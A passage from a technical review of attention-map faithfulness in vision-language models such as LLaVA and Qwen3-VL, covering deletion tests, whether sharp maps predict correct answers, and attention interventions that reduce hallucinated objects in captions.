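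The paper compares several maps in a deletion test on Qwen3-VL-4B, using questions from TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, and GQA, which asks about objects and their relations. For each map, the researchers greyed out the parts of the picture under the eight highest-scoring cells, an eighth of its area, and counted how many correct answers changed.

| Map that chose the region | Answers changed, TextVQA (%) | Answers changed, GQA (%) |
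|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| Covering one cell at a time | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| Attention weighted by gradients | 36.8 | 17.1 |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Attention, last layer | 18.3 | 4.2 |
| None (random region) | 8.2 | 4.5 |

Regions chosen by attention affected the model's answers about twice as much as random regions on TextVQA, but slightly less on GQA. Weighting attention by gradients made it much more faithful on both datasets, unlike in the X-ray audit. Masking regions with blur instead of grey changed no TextVQA result by more than about one point.

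The comparison slightly disadvantages attention maps. The maps included attention sinks, and Zhang and colleagues showed that removing sinks from Qwen3-VL-8B's maps makes them far better at locating the object. Nobody has yet run this deletion test on maps without sinks. *AnswerMap* also tested a version of localization heads, which did no better than a random map. But it chose the heads separately for each picture, which Kang and colleagues had already found to work worse than using the same heads for every picture.

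How well an attention map matches the model's answer also depends on the model. In a second test, the researchers asked each model to point at an object and checked whether the map gave that spot a higher value than a random one. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, attention from the best layer scored 0.38 in Qwen3-VL-4B and 0.63 in the 8B version. *AnswerMap* scored 0.82 in both.

Averages over a dataset may hide similar differences between pictures. According to *AnswerMap*, *Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the faithfulness of attention varies from input to input, and that often no single attended region is necessary.

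A changed answer does not always prove that the model relied on the covered region. *AnswerMap* also removed whole pictures and recorded which answers stayed correct. Covering the map's region changed 22 per cent of the TextVQA answers that had stayed correct without the picture and 57 per cent of those that had not. Covering a random region changed only 2.4 per cent of the answers that had stayed correct. A partly covered picture can evidently mislead a model that would have guessed correctly from the question alone.

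Gröpl, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Gradient Grounding*, measure the model's uncertainty about its next word by the entropy of the probabilities of all possible next tokens, with the same formula that Kang and colleagues applied to clusters of patches. The entropy is 0.69 if two words have a probability of 0.5 each, and 0.06 if one has 0.99 and the other 0.01. For every image token, the researchers then compute how strongly a small change to that token would change the entropy, and use the result as the token's brightness in the map. This method doesn't require choosing heads or knowing the right answer.

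The method uses the map to choose parts of the picture to enlarge, and gives the model these close-ups along with the original. ViCrop, an older method, does the same with an attention map. The table shows scores for LLaVA-1.6.

| Input | TextVQA | V\* | DocVQA | InfoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 65.8 | 57.6 | 64.9 | 24.7 |
| With attention-based close-up | 68.7 | 61.8 | 51.4 | 28.2 |
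| With entropy-gradient close-ups | 68.0 | 73.3 | 65.1 | 33.9 |

Attention maps did slightly better on TextVQA and much worse on the other three benchmarks, which cover small details, documents and infographics. But the methods also crop images differently. ViCrop usually takes one close-up, while Gröpl and colleagues take two and keep zooming in until the map stops becoming more compact. After a single round of zooming, their score on V\* was 60.7, slightly below ViCrop's, so most of their advantage on V\* must come from the repeated zooming. On documents, their method stayed ahead with only one round (65.4) and with only one region (61.3).

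These scores measure how well each map can be used to choose helpful close-ups. A close-up gives the model new detail, which may itself change the answer, so the scores do not show which part of the picture the original answer depended on.

### Whether a sharp map means a correct answer

Users may trust an answer more when the heatmap has one compact bright region. Mann and colleagues measured the sharpness of attention maps in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. For each layer, they averaged the maps over heads and over the words of the answer. They then computed the entropy over the patches, which is low when a few patches receive most of the attention, and counted the separate bright regions beyond the first.

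Neither entropy nor the number of extra regions predicted whether the answer was right. Their correlations with correctness were −0.012 and 0.001, respectively, where 0 means no linear relation. The sample of 3,090 questions consisted of 1,000 about whether an object is present, 90 open-ended ones, and 2,000 about counting and spatial relations. The confidence intervals extend no further than 0.05 from zero, so any overall linear relation must be very weak.

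*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same two correlations. The two papers share a lead author, a code repository, the sample size and both confidence intervals, so the second describes the same experiment rather than a replication.

The mix of question types in the sample cannot explain the whole result. On the questions about object presence alone, sharpness distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance in all three models. Mixing could still explain part of the result, because different questions call for different maps. Attention should settle on one region for "Is there a chair?" but on three for counting three people, so opposite relations between sharpness and correctness could cancel out across the sample. Mann and colleagues found that correct answers with scattered attention mostly came from questions about the whole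 scene, such as whether it was raining.

A more serious limit is that neither measure depends on where the attention falls, so a map concentrated on the wrong object still counts as sharp. The experiment therefore refutes the idea that a sharp map means a correct answer, but not the idea that attention to the relevant object makes a correct answer more likely.

A neural network trained on LLaVA's complete attention maps from all 32 layers predicted correctness better, scoring 0.73 on the scale where 0.5 is chance. Agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question scored 0.78, and a classifier trained on the model's hidden states scored 0.96. Attention maps therefore contain some information about correctness, but not in a form a person could see.

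The figure for hidden states needs confirmation because *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* lists the same scores, to three decimal places, on two quite different benchmarks for all three models. Such a match is very unlikely if the team measured them separately.

*Encoded but Unused* (2026) measures where attention falls by dividing the attention inside and outside an object by the number of tokens in each area, so that large objects gain no advantage. Suppose a dog covers 20 of 576 image tokens and receives 10 per cent of the attention to the image. The average is 0.10/20, or 0.0050 per token, inside the dog and 0.90/556, or 0.0016, elsewhere. Dividing the dog's average by the sum of the two averages gives 0.76, compared with 0.5 for evenly spread attention.

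*VAttnPO* (2026) uses a different control for location. It compared the attention in eight Qwen3-VL-8B responses to each of 200 inputs with a reference map based on the correct answer, then repeated the comparison with the map's patches shuffled. Shuffling keeps the map equally sharp, but the map no longer lines up with the image. The paper concludes that attention neither causally explains an answer nor guarantees that it is correct, but is not arbitrary with respect to the model's behaviour. The reference map requires the correct answer, so a user could not apply this comparison to a question whose answer is unknown.

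*AnswerMap* offers a signal that a user could have before knowing whether an answer is correct. When a model answers that an object is in the picture, the highest score on the map indicates how strongly the model recognises the object anywhere in it. Qwen3-VL-4B gave 4,006 such answers on POPE, and 223 were false. The highest score separated true answers from false ones at 0.83 on the same scale.

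The false claims also depended on particular parts of the picture. Covering the map's region reversed 69.5 per cent of them, compared with 41.0 per cent of the true ones. Covering a random region reversed 11.2 per cent of the false claims and 1.4 per cent of the true ones, so false claims were less stable in general. Still, many of them must have come from something in the picture that the model misidentified as the object.

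### When the right region precedes a wrong answer

A model can also attend to the relevant evidence and still answer wrongly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Seeing but Not Believing*, using images in which people had marked the evidence for each question. They compared how much attention the marked and unmarked image tokens received in each layer, separately for right and wrong answers. In the deeper layers of several model families, the marked tokens received more attention than the unmarked ones even when the answer was wrong. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this happened from about layer 16 to layer 26.

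Liu and colleagues take this to mean that models often detect the evidence but do not use it, partly because familiar word combinations override what the picture shows. In one of their examples, the model reads the brand name "logitech" and adds "nano receiver", a phrase that often appears with it in text.

Higher attention to a region does not guarantee that the model perceives the details in it. If the question is about the number on a player's shirt, a head may attend to the shirt even though the vision encoder has blurred the digits. The text tokens would then receive information about the shirt but not the number.

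*SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of failure when models answer questions about differences between pictures. In the first, the model hardly attends to the part that differs and appears to guess. In the second, it attends to the right part but describes the wrong attribute. The paper interprets the second failure as a made-up explanation overriding the visual evidence, but attention maps alone cannot rule out that the evidence was too blurred to use.

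Mann and colleagues examined one such failure in PaliGemma. They showed the model a picture of a dog wearing a red collar and asked whether the dog had a collar. Attention focused on one compact region of the dog, but the model answered "No" with a probability of 0.55. The logit lens showed that support for "Yes" rose up to layer 10 and had fallen back by layer 14. This looks like later layers suppressing visual evidence, but "Yes" could also have risen because it is a common answer to such questions. Running the model on the same dog without its collar would show whether the early rise depended on the picture.

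Such cases may not account for most errors. Mann and colleagues examined 100 wrong answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE and found sharp attention on the relevant object in about 15 per cent of them. Liu and colleagues call the phenomenon they describe widespread, but their criterion is looser because it only requires the evidence to receive more attention than the rest of the picture.

Their remedy is to show the model its own evidence again:

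1. On about 100 marked pictures, find the tenth of the layers whose attention best separates evidence from background.
2. For a new question, average the maps from those layers.
3. Replace any patch that is more than ten times as bright as each of its neighbours with the neighbours' average.
4. Smooth the map, lay it over the picture so that the bright regions stand out, and ask the question again.

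The third step should remove many attention sinks, although Liu and colleagues attribute the isolated bright patches to textures and edges that resemble the real evidence. The method needs no further training and improved accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models. Because highlighting adds no detail to the evidence, the improvement suggests that in some cases the picture already contained the necessary detail at a usable resolution, but the model had failed to use it.

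Asking a model again with any altered input changes some of its wrong answers, so a remedy that highlights the map's region needs to be compared with highlighting a random region. *AnswerMap* reports a similar comparison using close-ups. Qwen3-VL-4B answered 42 of 500 TextVQA questions wrongly. Adding a close-up of the map's region corrected 50 per cent of these answers, but adding a random close-up corrected 38 per cent. The random close-ups also spoiled more right answers and lowered overall accuracy from 91.6 to 89.0 per cent, while the map's close-ups raised it to 92.4 per cent.

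### Little evidence from cross-attention models

None of these studies tested maps from BLIP, Flamingo or Llama 3.2 Vision. Mann and colleagues call the maps they study cross-attention, but all three of their models use joint attention. They list Llama 3.2 Vision among the models that still need testing. DLR's visual grounder comes closest because it has a separate attention layer for the image. However, its queries are learned vectors adjusted to the text, and its training makes it unrepresentative of an ordinary cross-attention layer.

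A deletion test on Llama 3.2 Vision 90B would be informative because ablation has already shown which of its cross-attention layers the answers depend on. An experimenter could cover the image regions marked by a middle layer, then those marked by a late layer, and compare both with covering random regions. Covering the late layer's regions might change the answers as much as covering the middle layer's, since the text representations it receives already contain information from the picture. In that case, the late layer's map would correctly mark the evidence even though the model could have given the same answer without that layer.

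## What happens when attention to the image is changed

If certain heads carry visual evidence, strengthening them or directing their attention to the relevant image patches should change a model's answers in a predictable direction. Researchers have mostly tried this to stop models from describing objects that are not in the image. It often works, but changing a part of the network that does little in normal use may also improve the answers, so an improvement alone does not show where grounding happens.

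### Raising attention while the model writes

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 2,000 photographs. They compared the model's attention when it named 4,397 real objects and 1,842 invented ones. In layers 5 to 18, attention to the image was higher for the real objects, so they tried raising it. In every head of those layers, they add an amount to each image token's score before the softmax:

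new score = old score + α × (average of |score| over all heads in the layer)

They set α to about 0.5, and average over heads to favour patches on which many heads agree.

Suppose a text token has a score of 3, a patch on a dog 2 and a patch of sky 0, and the averages are 2 for the dog and 1 for the sky. The formula raises the dog's score to 3 and the sky's to 0.5. The image's total weight rises from 0.29 to 0.52, but the dog's share of that weight rises only from 88 to 92 per cent. In this example, the formula mostly increases attention to the image as a whole and barely changes how that attention is divided between the patches.

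The table shows the effect on captions for 500 photographs. F1 combines the accuracy of the objects mentioned with the share of real objects that the captions include.

| Model | Captions with an invented object (%) | Invented share of object mentions (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 53.0 → 25.0 | 15.6 → 6.7 | 76.7 → 76.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 49.8 → 25.8 | 14.6 → 8.8 | 78.2 → 77.3 |
| Shikra-7B | 57.6 → 23.8 | 15.7 → 9.4 | 75.3 → 72.7 |
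| MiniGPT-4-7B | 31.8 → 21.4 | 12.0 → 8.0 | 71.1 → 70.8 |

These effects are large, but they depend on caption length. Stopping the unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B after 64 tokens lowers the share of captions with an invented object from 53.0 to 23.8 per cent. Raising attention to the image under the same limit lowers it further, to 18.2 per cent. Most of the 28-point gain therefore comes from the later parts of long captions.

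Zhong, He and colleagues (2026), in *AdaIAT*, found that Jiang's method and an older one called PAI also make those later parts of captions repetitive. In one example, PAI led the model to keep describing the same clock tower. Putting more weight on the image leaves less for the words already written, so the model repeats them. This repetition also gives the model fewer chances to invent something.

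A later method, from *Attention to details, logits to truth* (2026), refocuses attention and also changes how the model searches for its next words. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, its share of captions with invented objects was 15.5 per cent lower than PAI's, which Jiang's method had only roughly matched. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the share fell from 29.4 to 17.8 per cent with a similar F1. These figures reflect both changes, so they do not isolate the effect of attention.

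*SAVAA* (2026) adjusts the boost at each step of writing and compares different maximum factors. Qwen3-VL-8B invented objects in 48.8 per cent of captions with a maximum of 1.1, in 39.6 per cent with 1.4 and in 7.4 per cent with 2.0. F1 was 75.4 at 1.1 and almost the same at 1.4 (75.0), but fell to 55.9 at 2.0. Judging by the F1 scores, captions covered about 64 per cent of the real objects at 1.1 and about 39 per cent at 2.0, so the model invented fewer objects at 2.0 partly because it mentioned fewer objects overall. The same range of settings made almost no difference in LLaVA-NeXT-7B and InternVL3.5-8B.

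### Scaling selected heads

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, changed only a few heads, in LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B. They replaced each head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. A head is "positive" if this does the most harm on questions the model had answered correctly, and "negative" if it helps the most on questions the model had got wrong. They kept the top ten of each kind for every type of question, and multiplied their outputs by 1 + λ for positive heads and 1 − λ for negative ones, where

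λ = (head's effect − smallest effect) / (largest effect − smallest effect)

The strongest positive head therefore counts double, the strongest negative head is removed, and the weakest head in each group is unchanged. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on 12,647 yes-or-no questions from GQA.

| Change | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 87.0 |
| Positive heads removed | 82.3 | 82.3 |
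| Negative heads removed | 88.5 | 90.9 |
| Ten random heads removed | 84.6 | 87.3 |
| Both groups rescaled | 89.5 | 91.7 |

Removing the negative heads achieves about four fifths of the gain from rescaling. Strengthening the heads that supposedly carry the evidence adds at most about a point.

The negative heads probably don't misread the picture either. In LLaVA, the same three heads were negative for all seven question types. They are head 11 in each of the last three layers, where blocking the image has little effect. These heads may simply push the model toward one answer. A head that favours "yes" helps when "yes" is right and does harm otherwise. For InstructBLIP's colour questions, four heads are on both the positive and negative lists, which is to be expected if they reinforce whichever answer the model already favours.

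Results on POPE also suggest a shift toward answering "yes". When Wang and colleagues applied the GQA settings to LLaVA, it recognised 79.8 per cent of the objects that were present in the subset about common objects, up from 76.7. But if half of those questions concern absent objects, which fits the reported F1 scores, it also wrongly confirmed about 7 per cent of the absent ones, up from about 5. A shift toward "yes" can't explain all of the improvement, since accuracy also rose by one to three points on COCO-QA, where answers are open-ended.

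Wang and colleagues chose the heads on the same questions they used for testing, which could inflate the gain. About half of the gain remained when they chose LLaVA's heads on a random tenth of the questions, and nearly 90 per cent remained when they used a fifth. The test set still included the questions used for selection.

### Training toward annotated regions

Instead of adjusting a finished model, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2025), in *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens*, trained attention to go to the right place. They add a second term to the usual training loss:

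loss = next-word loss + λ × average over layers of Σ P log(P / Q)

Q is the last answer token's attention to the image, averaged over heads, and P is a target map built from annotations. For a question about where two lines cross, the target covers the crossings. For an object annotated with a box, it covers a line through the middle of the box. For example, the target might put 0.7 on the first of four patches and 0.1 on each of the others. The loss is then 0.45 if attention is spread evenly, 1.03 if attention is 0.1 on the first patch and 0.3 on each of the others, and 0 if attention matches the target exactly. λ is 1.

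The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning that includes this term (accuracy in per cent).

| Task | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Counting line crossings | 49.1 → 55.7 | 62.6 → 70.2 |
| Saying whether a line joins two points | 46.8 → 53.5 | 53.8 → 62.2 |
| Pointing at a red grid cell | 20.4 → 40.8 | 28.6 → 44.9 |
| Pointing at an object in a photograph | 9.5 → 16.5 | 26.3 → 35.8 |
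| Drawing a box (RefCOCO validation) | not tested | 90.65 → 91.45 |

The test sets are small. The line-crossing set has 240 images, a fifth of the total, so Qwen's gain of 7.6 points there amounts to about 18 images. Still, every comparison shows a gain. Training on photographs with the extra term also helped Qwen on the grid task, which it had not been trained on (19.3 per cent, against 11.2 with ordinary fine-tuning).

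In their 2026 work on Angular Relevance, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki train the image tokens themselves and leave attention alone. Their extra loss turns the final vectors of patches on a cat toward the vector the model uses to produce "cat", and turns background patches away from it. Angular Relevance measures this same angle, so the maps were almost bound to improve. They did, while the model's written boxes improved much less:

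| Qwen2.5-VL-7B on RefCOCO validation | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of map with object | 66.2 | 66.8 | 73.4 |
| Written boxes correct (%) | 90.1 | 90.6 | 91.8 |

Qwen had little room to improve on boxes. LLaVA-1.5-7B had plenty, but its box score rose only from 52.9 to 54.2 per cent, even though its maps gained 4.5 points over the original model. Training did no visible harm on other tasks. Qwen's POPE score rose from 86.8 to 89.9, compared with 87.5 after ordinary fine-tuning, and its score on general questions about photographs rose slightly.

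### From "it helps" to "it happens here"

An intervention that improves grounding does not show that grounding happens where the intervention was made. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) made a similar point about text-only models, noting that a successful edit does not show that its location was necessary or the best choice.

The clearest demonstration is in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025), which tests a known method for making a model's answers more truthful on Alpaca-7B, a text-only model. The method selects the 16 heads whose outputs best separate true from false answers, then shifts those outputs. With the standard shift, editing these heads worked far better than editing random sets of 16, which looks like good evidence that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

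Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both did nearly as well as training the output matrices of every attention layer. Five of 24 single heads picked at random were enough. The standard shift had favoured the selected heads because the method used the same data to compute the shift and choose the heads. A comparison with random heads is therefore only fair if the random heads get an intervention fitted to them.

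Jiang's results contain a similar warning. The table shows what happened when Jiang and colleagues raised attention in other layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Layers changed | Captions with an invented object (%) | Invented share of object mentions (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 15.6 | 76.7 |
| 0 to 4 | 31.0 | 10.4 | 77.1 |
| 5 to 18 | 25.0 | 6.7 | 76.1 |
| 19 to 26 | 53.4 | 14.3 | 77.5 |
| 27 to 31 | 53.4 | 15.7 | 77.2 |

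The failure in late layers fits the knockout experiments, which showed that LLaVA needs little from the image there, but the success in layers 0 to 4 does not. Changing these five layers gave nearly four fifths of the improvement that came from changing the fourteen middle layers, without lowering F1. Yet the model answers questions almost as well when its text can't take in anything useful from the image that early. Extra image information evidently helps in layers that normally contribute little of it. There is disagreement even about the late layers, as *See Only When Needed* (2026) intervenes mainly in deeper layers, and only at words it classifies as risky.

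The gain also depends little on particular heads, at least in LLaVA. When Jiang and colleagues boosted each head's own scores without averaging over heads, 26.6 per cent of captions contained an invented object, compared with 25.0 per cent with averaging. A general shift of attention toward the image would explain this. In Shikra, averaging made a large difference (45.8 per cent without it, 23.8 per cent with it), so the choice of image patches probably matters in that model.

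Captions can also improve when attention shifts away from the image. Zhong and colleagues raised attention to the words the model had already written, in the same layers 5 to 18 of LLaVA-1.5, which reduced the weight on the image. A refined version of this method cut the share of captions with invented objects by 35.8 per cent and kept the wording varied. They argue that the written words contain a condensed account of the picture, which is plausible, but the result means that an improvement from changing these layers is not specific to reading image patches. *FADE* (2026) got a smaller improvement, from 49.8 to 46.6 per cent, by damping the feed-forward network in layer 20, which has no access to other tokens.

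Checking where the added attention lands can show whether an intervention redirects attention toward an object or increases it across the whole image. *Prefill-Time Intervention for Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) rescales each head's attention to the image to sum to one, then compares the share inside the object before and after the intervention. If that share stays the same, the intervention has increased attention across the whole image.

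In V-SEAM, Wang and colleagues removed random heads but did not rescale them. A fair comparison would scale ten random heads by factors chosen to raise accuracy, as they did for the selected heads.

The best control is in Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi's *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026). They selected 32 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B by how far attention to the image dropped around invented objects and by the effect of ablating the heads. They then trained adapters, small add-ons that changed only these heads. For comparison, they trained adapters the same way on 32 random heads, with the same number in each layer. On 200 photographs, 10 per cent of captions contained an invented object with adapters on the selected heads, compared with 40 per cent with adapters on the random heads, which was no better than using no adapter.

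So the choice of heads mattered here, unlike in Wang and Veitch's experiment. It is less clear what the selected heads control. The training examples included short captions as the preferred answers, and the adapter cut captions from 61 words to 28 in the main test, so these heads might be good places to train the model to write shorter captions. Sandhu and colleagues say that the control does not establish better grounding. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the adapter left invented objects in 26.5 per cent of captions in the main test on 400 photographs, compared with 10 per cent in the control test.

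They also tried an intervention that does not shorten captions. It lowers the logits of all object words when the selected heads put less than 8 per cent of their attention on the image. At 5 per cent, for example, each of these logits drops by 0.3. Used alone, this reduced the share of captions with invented objects from 37 to 31 per cent, but the share of object mentions that were invented did not fall significantly.

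The training methods lack a control that uses wrong maps. The target map for a line-crossing question marks where the lines cross, information that ordinary fine-tuning does not provide. Training with the same maps shuffled between pictures would show how much of the gain depends on the right locations, but Esmaeilkhani and Latecki report no such run. They did vary which layers the extra loss covers. In Qwen, covering all layers gave 70.2 per cent on line crossings and covering only the last gave 65.4. Covering only the middle layers, 13 to 16, gave 63.0, hardly more than the 62.6 without the extra loss. Perhaps the middle layers already attended well enough, but the result does not support the idea that they are the place to improve grounding.

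Training may also make a map less informative about the answer. The extra loss rewards attention to the right place whether or not the answer uses the information there, so a model could learn to produce a correct-looking map as a separate skill. One could check for this by covering the highlighted patches before and after training and seeing whether training made the answers depend on them more. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki ran a patch-replacement test on Angular Relevance, but its starting accuracy, 91.8 per cent, is the score of the model trained with the extra loss, and they give no matching result for the original model. The test therefore supports the trained model's map but doesn't show that training made it more faithful.

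### Cross-attention layers remain untested

No published study appears to have raised, rescaled or retrained attention in this way in the cross-attention layers of Llama 3.2 Vision or a Flamingo-style model. The closest work is by Lee and colleagues, who removed image tokens from Llama's cross-attention layers to save computation. V-SEAM presents InstructBLIP as a cross-attention model. InstructBLIP does have cross-attention layers in a module that condenses the image, but the heads that V-SEAM rescaled are in the language model, which uses self-attention.

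Cross-attention layers would allow a cleaner experiment than LLaVA, where raising the scores of image tokens both takes attention weight from the text and changes which patches stand out. A cross-attention head attends only to image tokens, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, and adding different amounts only redistributes attention among those tokens. To increase the image's overall influence on the text, an experimenter would multiply the layer's output, for example by 1.5, much as the tanh gates already scale it. Testing redistribution and scaling separately would show whether a model invents fewer objects because the image has more influence overall or because the model attends to the right part of it.

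Strengthening cross-attention one layer at a time in Llama 3.2 Vision 90B would also test whether the layers where this intervention works are the ones where image evidence normally enters. Ablation has already shown that the model doesn't need its earliest and latest cross-attention layers for most benchmark questions. If strengthening those layers reduced invented objects as much as strengthening the middle ones, a successful intervention would be weak evidence of where image evidence normally enters.
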